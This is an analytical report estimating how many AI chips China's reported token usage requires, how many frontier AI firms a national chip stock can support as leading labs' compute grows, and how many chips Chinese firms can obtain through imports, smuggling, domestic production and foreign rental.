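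At Corvino's rate, producing even 200 trillion tokens a day, a low reading of "several hundred", would take more than 10 million H100e running nonstop. No published estimate of China's supply comes close to that. At the same rate, his 237,000 H100e would produce about 4.6 trillion tokens a day, roughly 3% of the official figure for March. Either the official figure is far too high or the average token takes far less chip time than he assumed.

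The best evidence on the rate comes from DeepSeek, which described one day of its own service, from noon on 27 February to noon on 28 February 2025. Its V3 and R1 models took in 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, or 776 billion in total. They ran on an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips, and on 278 servers at the peak, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. That is 17.8 million tokens per chip-hour, 22 times Corvino's rate. At DeepSeek's rate, 200 trillion tokens a day would take about 470,000 chips.

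### Why some tokens take more work

Much of the gap comes from counting together tokens that need very different amounts of work. Each new message in a conversation is sent with all the earlier text, and the chip can skip most of the work on that text if the operator has saved the results from last time. This reused text is called cached input. DeepSeek's total includes it, and the national totals probably do too. On that day in 2025, 342 billion of DeepSeek's 608 billion input tokens were cached.

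A chip can process many tokens of new input at once, which makes good use of its arithmetic speed. Generating output is slower because each token depends on the one before. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on Huawei's rival system, each of DeepSeek's H800s could process 4,026 tokens of new input a second or generate 1,850 tokens of output. At those rates, about 1,050 of the 1,814 chips were generating output, although output was only 22% of the tokens.

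Agents shift the mix much further towards cached text. *TokTier* (2026) analyses records from 43 software developers who used coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Over 4,265 sessions, the agents read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million, or nearly 300 read for each one written. Of the tokens read, 95.7% were cached. In a typical step, Claude Code sent the model about 126,000 tokens that it had already seen and 857 new ones. The saving shrinks when the agent pauses for long. On average, 96% of the next request was cached after a pause of less than a minute, compared with 17% after more than an hour.

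The mix of cached input, new input and output can change the number of chips needed by more than a factor of ten. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, put China's use at about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, according to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). With the mix in DeepSeek's early 2025 traffic, serving those tokens would take about 1.2 million H800s at DeepSeek's processing rates. With the mix of those coding agents, the new input and output would take only about 72,000. The second figure is a minimum because it assumes cached text takes no computing.

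In practice, cached text takes memory and time. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* describes a test by the Call Center Doctors, an American consultancy that rented the chips in September 2026 to run its coding agents on a DeepSeek model. The four chips could process about 20 billion tokens a day, or 208 million per chip-hour, but 96% of what the agents sent was repeated text. The server spent most of its time re-reading and wrote only 213 tokens a second, or 0.19 million per chip-hour. Its rate was therefore 260 times Corvino's if every token counts, but a quarter of his if only written tokens do.

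Larger models are also slower. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists measured speeds on H100 servers for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. With 5,000-token prompts and 500-token answers, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ran at 579 tokens a second on eight chips, and the smaller Mixtral 8x22B ran at 3,645. Text length mattered just as much. Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra ran at 5,200 tokens a second with 500-token prompts and 2,000-token answers, but at only 720 with 5,000-token prompts and 500-token answers.

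The number of chips needed also depends on how fast users get their answers. A chip can read the model's parameters from memory once and write the next token of many answers, so operators group requests into batches. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens a second in early 2025, while each writing chip produced 1,850, so it was working on about 90 answers at a time. Larger batches produce more tokens per chip but make each user wait longer, a trade-off described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. The firm's *DeepSeek R1 · GPU 对比* benchmark shows an H200 running R1 at 422 tokens a second when each user receives 59, 152 when each receives 98, and only 40 when each receives 136.

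Corvino's 222 tokens a second lies between the first two of those results, so it is a fair rate for a large model that answers quickly on an older chip and reuses none of its earlier work. It is too low for national totals that consist largely of cached text, and for newer hardware. A B200 produced 2,701 tokens a second at 59 tokens a second for each user, more than six times as many as the H200, though it counts as only 2.5 H100e.

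In its most recent disclosure, in October 2026, DeepSeek said that a single cluster serving its V4.1-Flash model processes 155 trillion tokens a day and would earn $38 per GPU-hour at off-peak prices. These figures are more extreme than anything in the early-2025 data, and the cluster handles more tokens than the whole of China reported in March. 龙, in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, describes an outside investor's estimate of the traffic behind them. The investor assumed that 97% of the tokens were cached, 2% were new input and 1% were output. At the off-peak prices that Tom's Hardware lists, a million tokens in that mix earns about 1.2 cents, so each GPU would have to process about 3.2 billion tokens an hour to earn $38.

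That figure needs a lot of caution. DeepSeek has not fully disclosed which GPUs the cluster uses, and the $38 is theoretical revenue, as *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*, an article by Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技, points out. The model is also unusually well suited to serving many users. It has 552 billion parameters but uses only about 8 billion of them to read a token and 16 billion to write one. DeepSeek also aims to keep cached results for more than 72 hours, so that an agent can return after a long break without the chips reprocessing everything.

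The table applies each rate to two national totals, with every chip busy all day.

| Source of the rate | Tokens per chip-hour | Chips for 200 trillion a day | Chips for 500 trillion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvino's assumption | 0.8 million | 10.4 million | 26 million |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1, February 2025 | 17.8 million | 470,000 | 1.2 million |
| Coding agents on four H200s, September 2026 | 208 million | 40,000 | 100,000 |
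| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, October 2026 (inferred) | about 3.2 billion | 2,600 | 6,500 |

A country couldn't plan its purchases from the bottom row, which assumes that it runs all its work on one small model and caches nearly everything. The top row would take about as many chips as the whole world had running in mid-2026. A reasonable guess for China's actual mix of chat, agents and video is a few hundred thousand to about 1.5 million H100e. The upper end applies DeepSeek's early-2025 rate to 500 trillion tokens and adds about a fifth more chips to cover the daily peak. Corvino's 431,000 falls inside that range.

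### Peaks and small fleets

DeepSeek needed 23% more servers at its peak than on average, a small margin for a service whose users are mostly awake at the same hours. It doubles its V4.1-Flash prices at peak times, which gives customers a reason to move less urgent work to other hours.

Smaller operators have a much harder time keeping their chips busy. The Call Center Doctors' agents used 51 billion tokens on their busiest day, and about 14 billion a day on average over most of September. To handle that busiest day on its own hardware, the firm would need three servers of the kind it tested, and on average they would be busy less than a quarter of the time. Renting just one would have cost about $13,200 a month, more than double what the firm paid for its Claude subscriptions. A country would need several times as many chips if thousands of firms each ran their own than if they all bought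 tokens from a few large providers.

### Which uses take the most chips

Most AI computing in China now goes to serving. CAICT forecast that serving would take 70.5% of the country's AI computing load in 2026, according to 世界新聞網's *AI推理需求爆發 中企搶建Token工廠 火山引擎市占奪冠* (2026). Corvino estimates a similar share of 77%, or 431,000 of 558,000 H100e.

Requests from business software are the largest item in Corvino's count, at about 50,000 H100e or 21% of serving, though he considers anything from 20,000 to 70,000 plausible. He started from American data. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At his rate, serving those tokens takes at least 41,000 H100e. He then added rough guesses for Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and others, and put Chinese demand at 40% of the American total because Chinese firms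 have built AI less deeply into their software. The 40% is a judgement, and agents may already have made it out of date.

Another 30,000 H100e goes to recommendation systems, which rank videos on Douyin or products on Taobao nearly around the clock. Much of this work runs on specialised chips unlike the H100. Corvino gives a further 45,000 to surveillance, military and industrial systems, and is least confident in that number. China has 600 to 700 million surveillance cameras, and matching faces or vehicles across them could take a lot of computing in data centres. None of these systems mainly generates text, so counting tokens would miss most of this demand.

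Casual chat needs few chips. Corvino assumes that about 300 million people each use about 1,000 tokens a day on a few short questions, or 0.3 trillion tokens a day in total. He estimates that this takes about 1,000 H100e, but his own rate of 0.8 million tokens per chip per hour gives nearly 16,000. To reach 1,000, each chip would have to process 12.5 million tokens an hour, which is close to what DeepSeek achieved with real chat traffic. Even much heavier use would need few chips. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI at the end of June 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026). If each of them used 10,000 tokens a day, they would need about 16,000 chips at DeepSeek's early-2025 rate and account for less than 2% of the national token total.

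A single business can use as many tokens as a city of chat users. The Call Center Doctors used 14 billion tokens a day, as many as 14 million people asking a few questions each. Excluding cached text, the firm used about 540 million tokens a day, as many as 540,000 casual users. The mix of input and output also varies between models. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that requests to MiniMax-M2.5 had long inputs and short outputs, as coding agents produce, while DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had the highest ratio of output to input. Two models with the same number of requests can therefore need very different numbers of chips.

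Video is the hardest use to measure because there is no fixed ratio between the chip time needed for a video token and a text token, and China's official totals don't separate the two. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, an article from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, names AI-generated video as the main reason for China's high total. ByteDance said in April 2026 that its Doubao models alone used more than 120 trillion tokens a day, most of the national figure at the time. The article puts Google's Gemini at about 14 trillion a day through its API in late 2025, and OpenAI at 8.6 trillion in October 2025.

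### Agents and the growth in demand

China's reported token use grew from 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 to 30 trillion in June 2025, according to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). Reported use then reached 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion in March 2026. CAICT's figure of 500 trillion for June 2026 would mean that use rose more than 3.5-fold in three months.

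Part of that last jump probably comes from a change in what the figures include. Doubao's use rose from 120 trillion to 180 trillion tokens a day between April and June, according to 李 (2026), *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*. If both national totals covered the same services, use of all other services in China would have risen from about 20 trillion tokens a day to 320 trillion that spring. CAICT also described its June figure as nearly four times the December 2025 level, which implies at least 125 trillion for that month, more than the 100 trillion the National Data Administration reported.

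Totals for 2025 as a whole depend even more on which tokens are counted. The National Data Administration counted 21.1 quadrillion tokens that year, according to Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026). The market research firm IDC counted 1.944 quadrillion sold through public clouds, 9% as many. The rest presumably passed through companies' own apps and internal systems. Zhang noted that no independent data was available to verify the official figures.

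Some of the growth is surely real, and agents are the most likely cause. An agent sends the whole record of its work back to the model at each step, so one task can use far more tokens than a conversation. TechNode reported in August 2026 that Tencent's Hunyuan 3 model received 68 times as many token calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2 had. OhmyNews' Korean article *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports a similar rise on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. Use of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash there reached 59 trillion tokens in the second week of November 2026, four times as many as two months earlier.

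Corvino modelled serving growing 2-fold, 5-fold and 10-fold by the end of 2026, with training held flat. His method gives a national stock of about 5 million, 11 million and 22 million H100e. Those projections assume that chips grow in step with serving work, and token totals are a bad guide to that work. National use in June 2025 was 30 trillion tokens a day, which would take about 70,000 chips at DeepSeek's early-2025 rate. By June 2026 it had grown 17-fold to 500 trillion, but if all those tokens had come from coding agents, they would have taken about the same number of chips. Real traffic didn't change that completely, but a large part of the rise could be repeated text, which takes little computing to process.

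Prices are better evidence that demand for chips has grown. Competition and better software had been lowering token prices for years, but CAICT found that the average price of Chinese model services nearly doubled between the second half of 2025 and 2026, while use rose several-fold. When price and quantity sold rise together, demand is usually growing faster than supply, although some of the price increase may reflect newer, more capable models.

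DeepSeek has had to ration its service, even though its serving system is the most efficient that any developer has publicly described. On 16 November 2026, it began limiting free users' conversation length and daily usage to reserve its chips for paying API customers. OhmyNews attributes the limits to a shortage of chips and data centres.

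## How many frontier firms can one stock carry, and for how long?

The number of leading developers a country can support depends on how many chips each one uses and how many the rest of the economy needs:

number of firms ≤ (usable stock − chips for all other AI) ÷ (research chips + serving chips per firm)

The usable stock is the chips running in clusters large enough for frontier work. The chips for all other AI run recommendation systems, cloud customers' software and the models of smaller developers and public bodies. Research chips are all the chips a firm uses to make its models, including those for the final training runs. A result of 3.4 means that the stock could supply three firms, with some chips left over. Three firms may not appear, because each also needs money, staff and customers.

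### How big the leading firms are

The best figures for firm size come from Epoch AI, which in September 2026 estimated how many chips, owned or rented, five American developers use. The estimates for the end of 2024 come from Epoch's documentation.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 4.5-fold |
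| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 3.0-fold |
| All five | 1.47 million | 6.13 million | | 4.2-fold |

The quality of the evidence varies a lot from row to row. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this power into chips by assuming that the company's purchases each year matched Nvidia's sales mix. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million from the power figure. The two methods agree less well for 2024, when the bill implies about 506,000 H100e. Epoch also sees a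 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads, in which case OpenAI had far fewer chips.

The figure for Anthropic starts from a memo that OpenAI, its main rival, wrote for investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, and it pays less for many of them because they are Amazon's Trainium2 instead of Nvidia's. One Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 for Anthropic, which makes a total above a million H100e plausible.

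For Google and Meta, the hard part is working out how much of the parent company's stock goes to its AI laboratory. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which Epoch assumes 69% were running. Google's finance chief said that around half of its machine-learning capacity went to the cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models took 35% of that half and 57% of the other, which makes 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million. Meta's figure depends on a similar guess that about half of its running chips went to its superintelligence division and the rest mostly to choosing posts and advertisements. SpaceXAI's total is the firmest, because the company has said how many chips it has at its Colossus sites in Memphis. (The documentation gives 635,000 instead of 615,000.)

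### Room for two firms or five

A final training run the size of Grok 4's takes 100,000 to 165,000 H100s for 100 days. A stock of 3.6 million frontier-usable H100e, which is in the range of recent estimates for China, could support more than twenty such runs at once and at least 80 in a year. The country would therefore have more than enough chips if it needed them only for final runs.

Whole firms use far more chips. The table divides the stock by the size of each American developer at the end of 2025, first with every chip available to frontier firms and then with half reserved for other uses.

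| Size of firm | Firms in 3.6 million | Firms if half is reserved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| SpaceXAI | 5.9 | 2.9 |

The stock could supply two firms the size of OpenAI or five the size of SpaceXAI, as long as nobody else in the country used any of the usable chips. With half the stock reserved, it could supply one firm the size of OpenAI or two the size of SpaceXAI. The five American developers together would need 6.1 million H100e, 1.7 times the stock.

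How much to reserve depends partly on which chips "usable" leaves out. If the 3.6 million counts only chips in large clusters, the country's smaller clusters can also handle work such as ranking videos or answering a bank's customers. The more of the other work they can do, the closer the answer is to the middle column. The right-hand column applies to a country that has counted all its running chips as usable.

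### What decides the answer

The number of firms rises in proportion to the stock and falls in proportion to firm size, so a one-third error in the stock estimate changes the number by a third. For firms the size of OpenAI, the range is 1.4 to 2.8. The share of the stock reserved for other uses matters more. Raising it from 20% to 70% cuts the number of firms by a factor of 2.7, and each additional percentage point removes a larger fraction of the remaining firms because less of the stock is left.

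Firm size varies the most, by a factor of 2.8 among the five American developers, or 4.6 from the bottom of SpaceXAI's interval to the top of DeepMind's. The Chinese developer Z.ai is much smaller. It spent $216 million on R&D compute in the year to June 2025, which at $1.50 to $3 an hour pays for 8,000 to 16,000 H100s running all year. The example stock could support more than 200 research programmes of that size. The stock could therefore carry anywhere from two firms to two hundred, depending mostly on what the country expects each firm to do.

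A firm can also compete with the leader without matching its chips. At the end of 2024, Anthropic had a little over half as many as OpenAI, yet its models were ahead at programming through much of 2025. Having many chips doesn't guarantee success either. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five companies able to spend the billions a cutting-edge model now takes, and judges that three have little to show for it. It is harshest on Meta, which in its view has never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model. Epoch estimates that Meta's division had nearly a million H100e.

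### Research multiplies, customers divide

The formula counts separate serving chips for every firm, which overstates how many more chips a country needs when it adds a firm. If two firms compete for the same customers, they split the requests, and the total may hardly change. Each firm still has to run its own experiments and train its own models.

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so at the end of the year it had roughly 870,000 H100e for each. Suppose a country's frontier services together have as many users as OpenAI, around a billion. Serving them would take 870,000 H100e in total, regardless of how many firms share the work, and each firm would need another 870,000 for R&D. The example stock of 3.6 million H100e could then support (3.6 − 0.87) ÷ 0.87, or 3.1 firms, one more than before. With half the stock reserved, it could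 still support only one.

This calculation somewhat understates the chips that several firms would need, since smaller services have a harder time keeping their chips busy at quiet hours and competition may increase total use. Research also limits the number of firms. Even if the country served no users, the stock could support only four research programmes the size of OpenAI's.

Anthropic devotes even more of its chips to research. Its IPO filing lists compute and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

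| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free use, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Serving customers took at most 44% of the total in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, while revenue grew 14-fold. Anthropic also told investors that customers had consistently wanted more than its chips could supply. A firm that puts at least two-thirds of its budget into research while customers are waiting evidently regards that research as the price of staying at the frontier. (The split is by spending and may differ somewhat by chips.)

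If Anthropic used half to two-thirds of its chips for research at the end of 2025, its research fleet was 600,000 to 800,000 H100e. OpenAI's research fleet would then have been only a little larger, although its total fleet was nearly 50% larger. Both research fleets were well above the 150,000 to 300,000 H100s that a frontier developer needed on average over 2024 or 2025, because the fleets grew so quickly that their year-end size was far above the average.

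### The country with the most chips

The United States offers a test of the formula because it has about 72% of the world's AI compute. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that this share is still growing.

If chips take a quarter to install, about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025. The five largest developers averaged 1.23 million each, or 38% of the total together, so the world had enough for 13 firms of that size. If installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million H100e were running. Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips in use, and the five developers' share would be about 47%. Both shares fit Epoch AI's May 2026 conclusion, based on rougher figures, that the five probably had less than half of the world's compute.

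Comparing the five developers with the American stock alone is more useful. If the United States had 72% of the running chips, it had about 11.5 million, and the five used at most 53% of them. Other users took about half, so it is reasonable to reserve half the stock for them in the worked example.

Among those other users, Google and Meta had up to 2.7 million H100e running outside their AI laboratories, in Google's cloud business and in the recommendation systems that both companies' advertising depends on. This is an upper bound because Anthropic rents some of Google's chips. Meta credits its recommendation systems with much of a 5% increase in time spent on Facebook and a 30% increase in time spent on Instagram videos. It earns more than $200 billion a year from advertising, so it has good reason to keep supplying these systems with chips. China had perhaps another 1.6 million H100e,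 based on its 10% share of chips sold.

That leaves about 5.6 million H100e that nobody has accounted for in detail. Epoch AI suggests that smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and systems for images, sound, biology and robotics use much of it. Some of it also runs frontier models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, and counting those chips could raise OpenAI's total by as much as about 25%.

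If the United States had given all its chips to frontier developers, it would have had enough for nine firms of average size, but none left for recommendation systems or for thousands of smaller AI companies. An economy that uses AI widely therefore needs a large reserve of chips beyond those its frontier developers use.

### Why more chips have not meant more firms

Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, which helps explain why the number of frontier firms stays small. Four of them (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) also develop models. A newcomer usually has to rent compute from a competitor or a specialist cloud company, and long-term contracts already commit much of what those companies own.

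Renting also became more expensive in 2026. Epoch AI estimated in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year, most likely because of OpenAI and Anthropic. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* reports that spot prices, for immediate short-term rental, have risen more than 40% since February. Large, secure blocks of chips cost much more. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, or $4.50 per H100e-hour. In August 2025, three-year contracts for similar chips cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour.

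A firm of SpaceXAI's size would pay $7 billion to $8.6 billion a year for chips at the 2025 prices, and about $24 billion at the price Google is paying. Few companies could afford either, and a firm with slightly worse models and fewer customers would find it very hard to pay the higher amount. The Dwarkesh post argues that the gap will widen as models improve, because a better model earns more from the same chip. If an H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, renting it should cost more than $250,000 a year, or 15 times the current spot price. The post concedes that millions of extra engineers would make each one less valuable.

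When chips are worth more to a competitor than to their owner, the owner may rent them out, as SpaceXAI did. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1, the site where xAI had built up its fleet, and part of Colossus 2. *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that by October the agreed payments had grown to about $3.1 billion a month into 2029, although Anthropic can withdraw with 90 days' notice from early 2027. SpaceX's two sites held about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, and Epoch thinks SpaceXAI kept about 1.1 million of them. The Google contract takes away another 280,000.

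SpaceXAI has one of the largest sites in the world and is still expanding. Epoch expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million H100e by early 2027. Even so, SpaceXAI found it worthwhile to rent computing capacity to its competitors. Meta may also start selling spare capacity. The American chip stock grew quickly during 2026, but a growing share of it went to firms that were already ahead.

Anthropic paid a high price for those chips. Its compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the previous quarter. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that the total included $5 billion for short-term capacity, which cost considerably more than the same chips under multi-year contracts. Anthropic could afford this because its sales had grown so fast. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30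 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

Leading firms can also borrow on a scale that others can't. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders provided $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs for Anthropic to lease. Broadcom, which makes those chips with Google, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. Holders of the guaranteed debt are also repaid first, so the guarantee accounts for only part of the difference. Another $15.2 billion is paying for five data centres, with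 Google guaranteeing the rent.

Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the largest developers. That is probably true of Anthropic and OpenAI, but the deals depended on suppliers who expected to sell many chips to Anthropic. A developer with modest sales has no supplier like Broadcom to vouch for it. In a country where chips are scarce, a government could set some aside for smaller firms, but only by taking them from the leaders or other users.

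### Firms that grow faster than the stock

These counts describe a single moment, and firms' compute has been growing faster than the stocks they draw on. OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. The five developers' combined compute grew 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled.

The world's AI computing capacity has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, but it grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The slowdown may not last. Capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft reached $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter to 2 million H100e.

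The leading firms' compute growth shows little sign of slowing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) finds that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 bill. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI in May gave OpenAI and Anthropic 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. If OpenAI filled all its new capacity with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it would then have 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e, or 3.2 to 3.8 times what it had a year earlier. Fourfold growth would therefore be slightly above this range for OpenAI in 2026.

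The next table repeats the worked example with each firm four times as large.

| Size of firm, one year on | Stock still 3.6 million | Stock tripled to 10.8 million | Tripled, half reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI × 4 (7.0 million) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic × 4 (4.8 million) | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| SpaceXAI × 4 (2.5 million) | 1.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

If the stock stays the same, it can no longer support even one firm of OpenAI's or Anthropic's size. This column also applies to a country that reached 3.6 million H100e only at the end of 2026, because its firms would be competing with OpenAI as it was then. Even a tripled stock supports fewer firms than the original stock did a year earlier.

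The decline is easy to project. If firms grow by a factor *f* each year and the stock by a factor *s*, the number of firms that fit is multiplied by *s* ÷ *f* every year. The time until the stock can no longer hold one firm is

years = ln(firms that fit today) ÷ ln(*f* ÷ *s*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to the example stock with nothing reserved and firms growing fourfold a year.

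| Growth of the stock | OpenAI-sized firms | Anthropic-sized firms | SpaceXAI-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 years | 0.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 2-fold a year | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 3-fold a year | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| 4-fold a year | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Reserving half the stock shortens every entry in a row by the same amount, which is six months if the stock doesn't grow, a year if it doubles annually and 2.4 years if it triples annually. With half reserved and the stock tripling every year, the other half becomes too small for one OpenAI-sized firm within about six weeks.

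The largest entries are only arithmetic, since a firm of SpaceXAI's size that grew fourfold a year for six years would need about 3 billion H100e. The smaller entries are more informative. If a country's stock grows much more slowly than the leading firms' stocks, it will be too small to match even one of them in a year or two, even if it starts with room for several. The country's firms could still operate, but the best-equipped one would have fewer chips than the leader even if it had every usable chip in the country.

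Better chips somewhat ease the demands of serving, because a firm buying the newest hardware needs fewer H100e to serve the same customers. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Epoch expects these gains to slow. The next upgrade, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, will raise serving capacity per chip only about 2.2-fold, compared with eightfold for the previous upgrade. Firms in a country that can't buy these chips don't get the improvement, so they need more H100e than the American figures imply.

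### From a fifth of the world's compute to four-fifths

The same arithmetic applies to the world as a whole. On Epoch's September medians, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 18% of the 16 million then running. Epoch AI worked through a scenario in which the two firms start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

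share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

One frontier firm's share of the stock doubles to about 40% in two and a half years and reaches a little over 80% after five. Six months later, that firm would need the whole stock.

Epoch calls this a naive illustration, and small changes in the growth rates change the date considerably. If the world's stock grows only 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, the two firms reach 80% in a little over three years. If the firms' growth also slows to threefold a year, they take nearly ten years.

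Other forecasters also expect concentration, some of them sooner. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, with the two firms taking half of the additions by the end of 2027. Each new generation of chips does three to five times as much work per watt as the last, so half of the newest capacity would provide more computing power than all earlier capacity combined. Patel's forecast assumes that chip factories and power suppliers keep up with the two firms' plans, and his own firm sells research on the companies he describes. AI 2027, published in 2025, projected smaller shares of 15% to 20% for the largest two or three developers.

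Both firms would have to slow down once they had taken most of the available chips, because they could then grow only as fast as manufacturers could make more. Epoch estimates that for them to keep quadrupling every year, the industry's capital spending would have to more than double annually, even after allowing for cheaper chips. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise the leaders' growth falls to that of the world's chip supply, and the number of firms a stock can carry stops shrinking, though by then it may be down to one or two.

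## How many chips can Chinese firms use?

In late 2026, Chinese firms could use roughly 4.5 to 6 million H100e, including chips they rented abroad. Perhaps 3.6 million of those were in clusters large enough to train frontier models. Both figures combine several uncertain estimates, because Chinese companies seldom say how many chips they have, smugglers hide their shipments, and cloud companies don't publish lists of their tenants. The government publishes a national total but doesn't explain which chips it includes.

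### Four ways to get chips

Aqib Zakaria published the most detailed count in ChinaTalk in April 2026. He added up the chips that Chinese firms had bought legally, smuggled in, made at home or rented abroad, and got 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of chips | H100e | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Nvidia's and AMD's sales |
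| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | Court cases, press reports, a simulation |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports, sales estimates |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Data-centre projects, tenders, a simulation |

The estimate of legal imports is the most reliable of the four, because Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue and designed most of these chips for Chinese buyers alone. The H20 makes up nearly half of the 460,000 and the H800 another quarter. Zakaria is less sure about the A100, because Nvidia sold it worldwide before October 2022 and he had to estimate China's share.

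Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the 904,000 domestic H100e, with 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, sold 470,000 chips, but they add only 70,500 H100e because each does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100. Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and five smaller designers account for the rest.

By Zakaria's figures, China holds about 2 million legally imported AI chips, 2.4 million domestic ones and nearly 400,000 smuggled ones. Together, these 4.8 million chips have the computing power of only 1.8 million H100s, or 1.8 million H100e. A headline figure of 4 or 5 million Chinese AI chips may therefore represent less than half the computing power of 4 or 5 million H100e.

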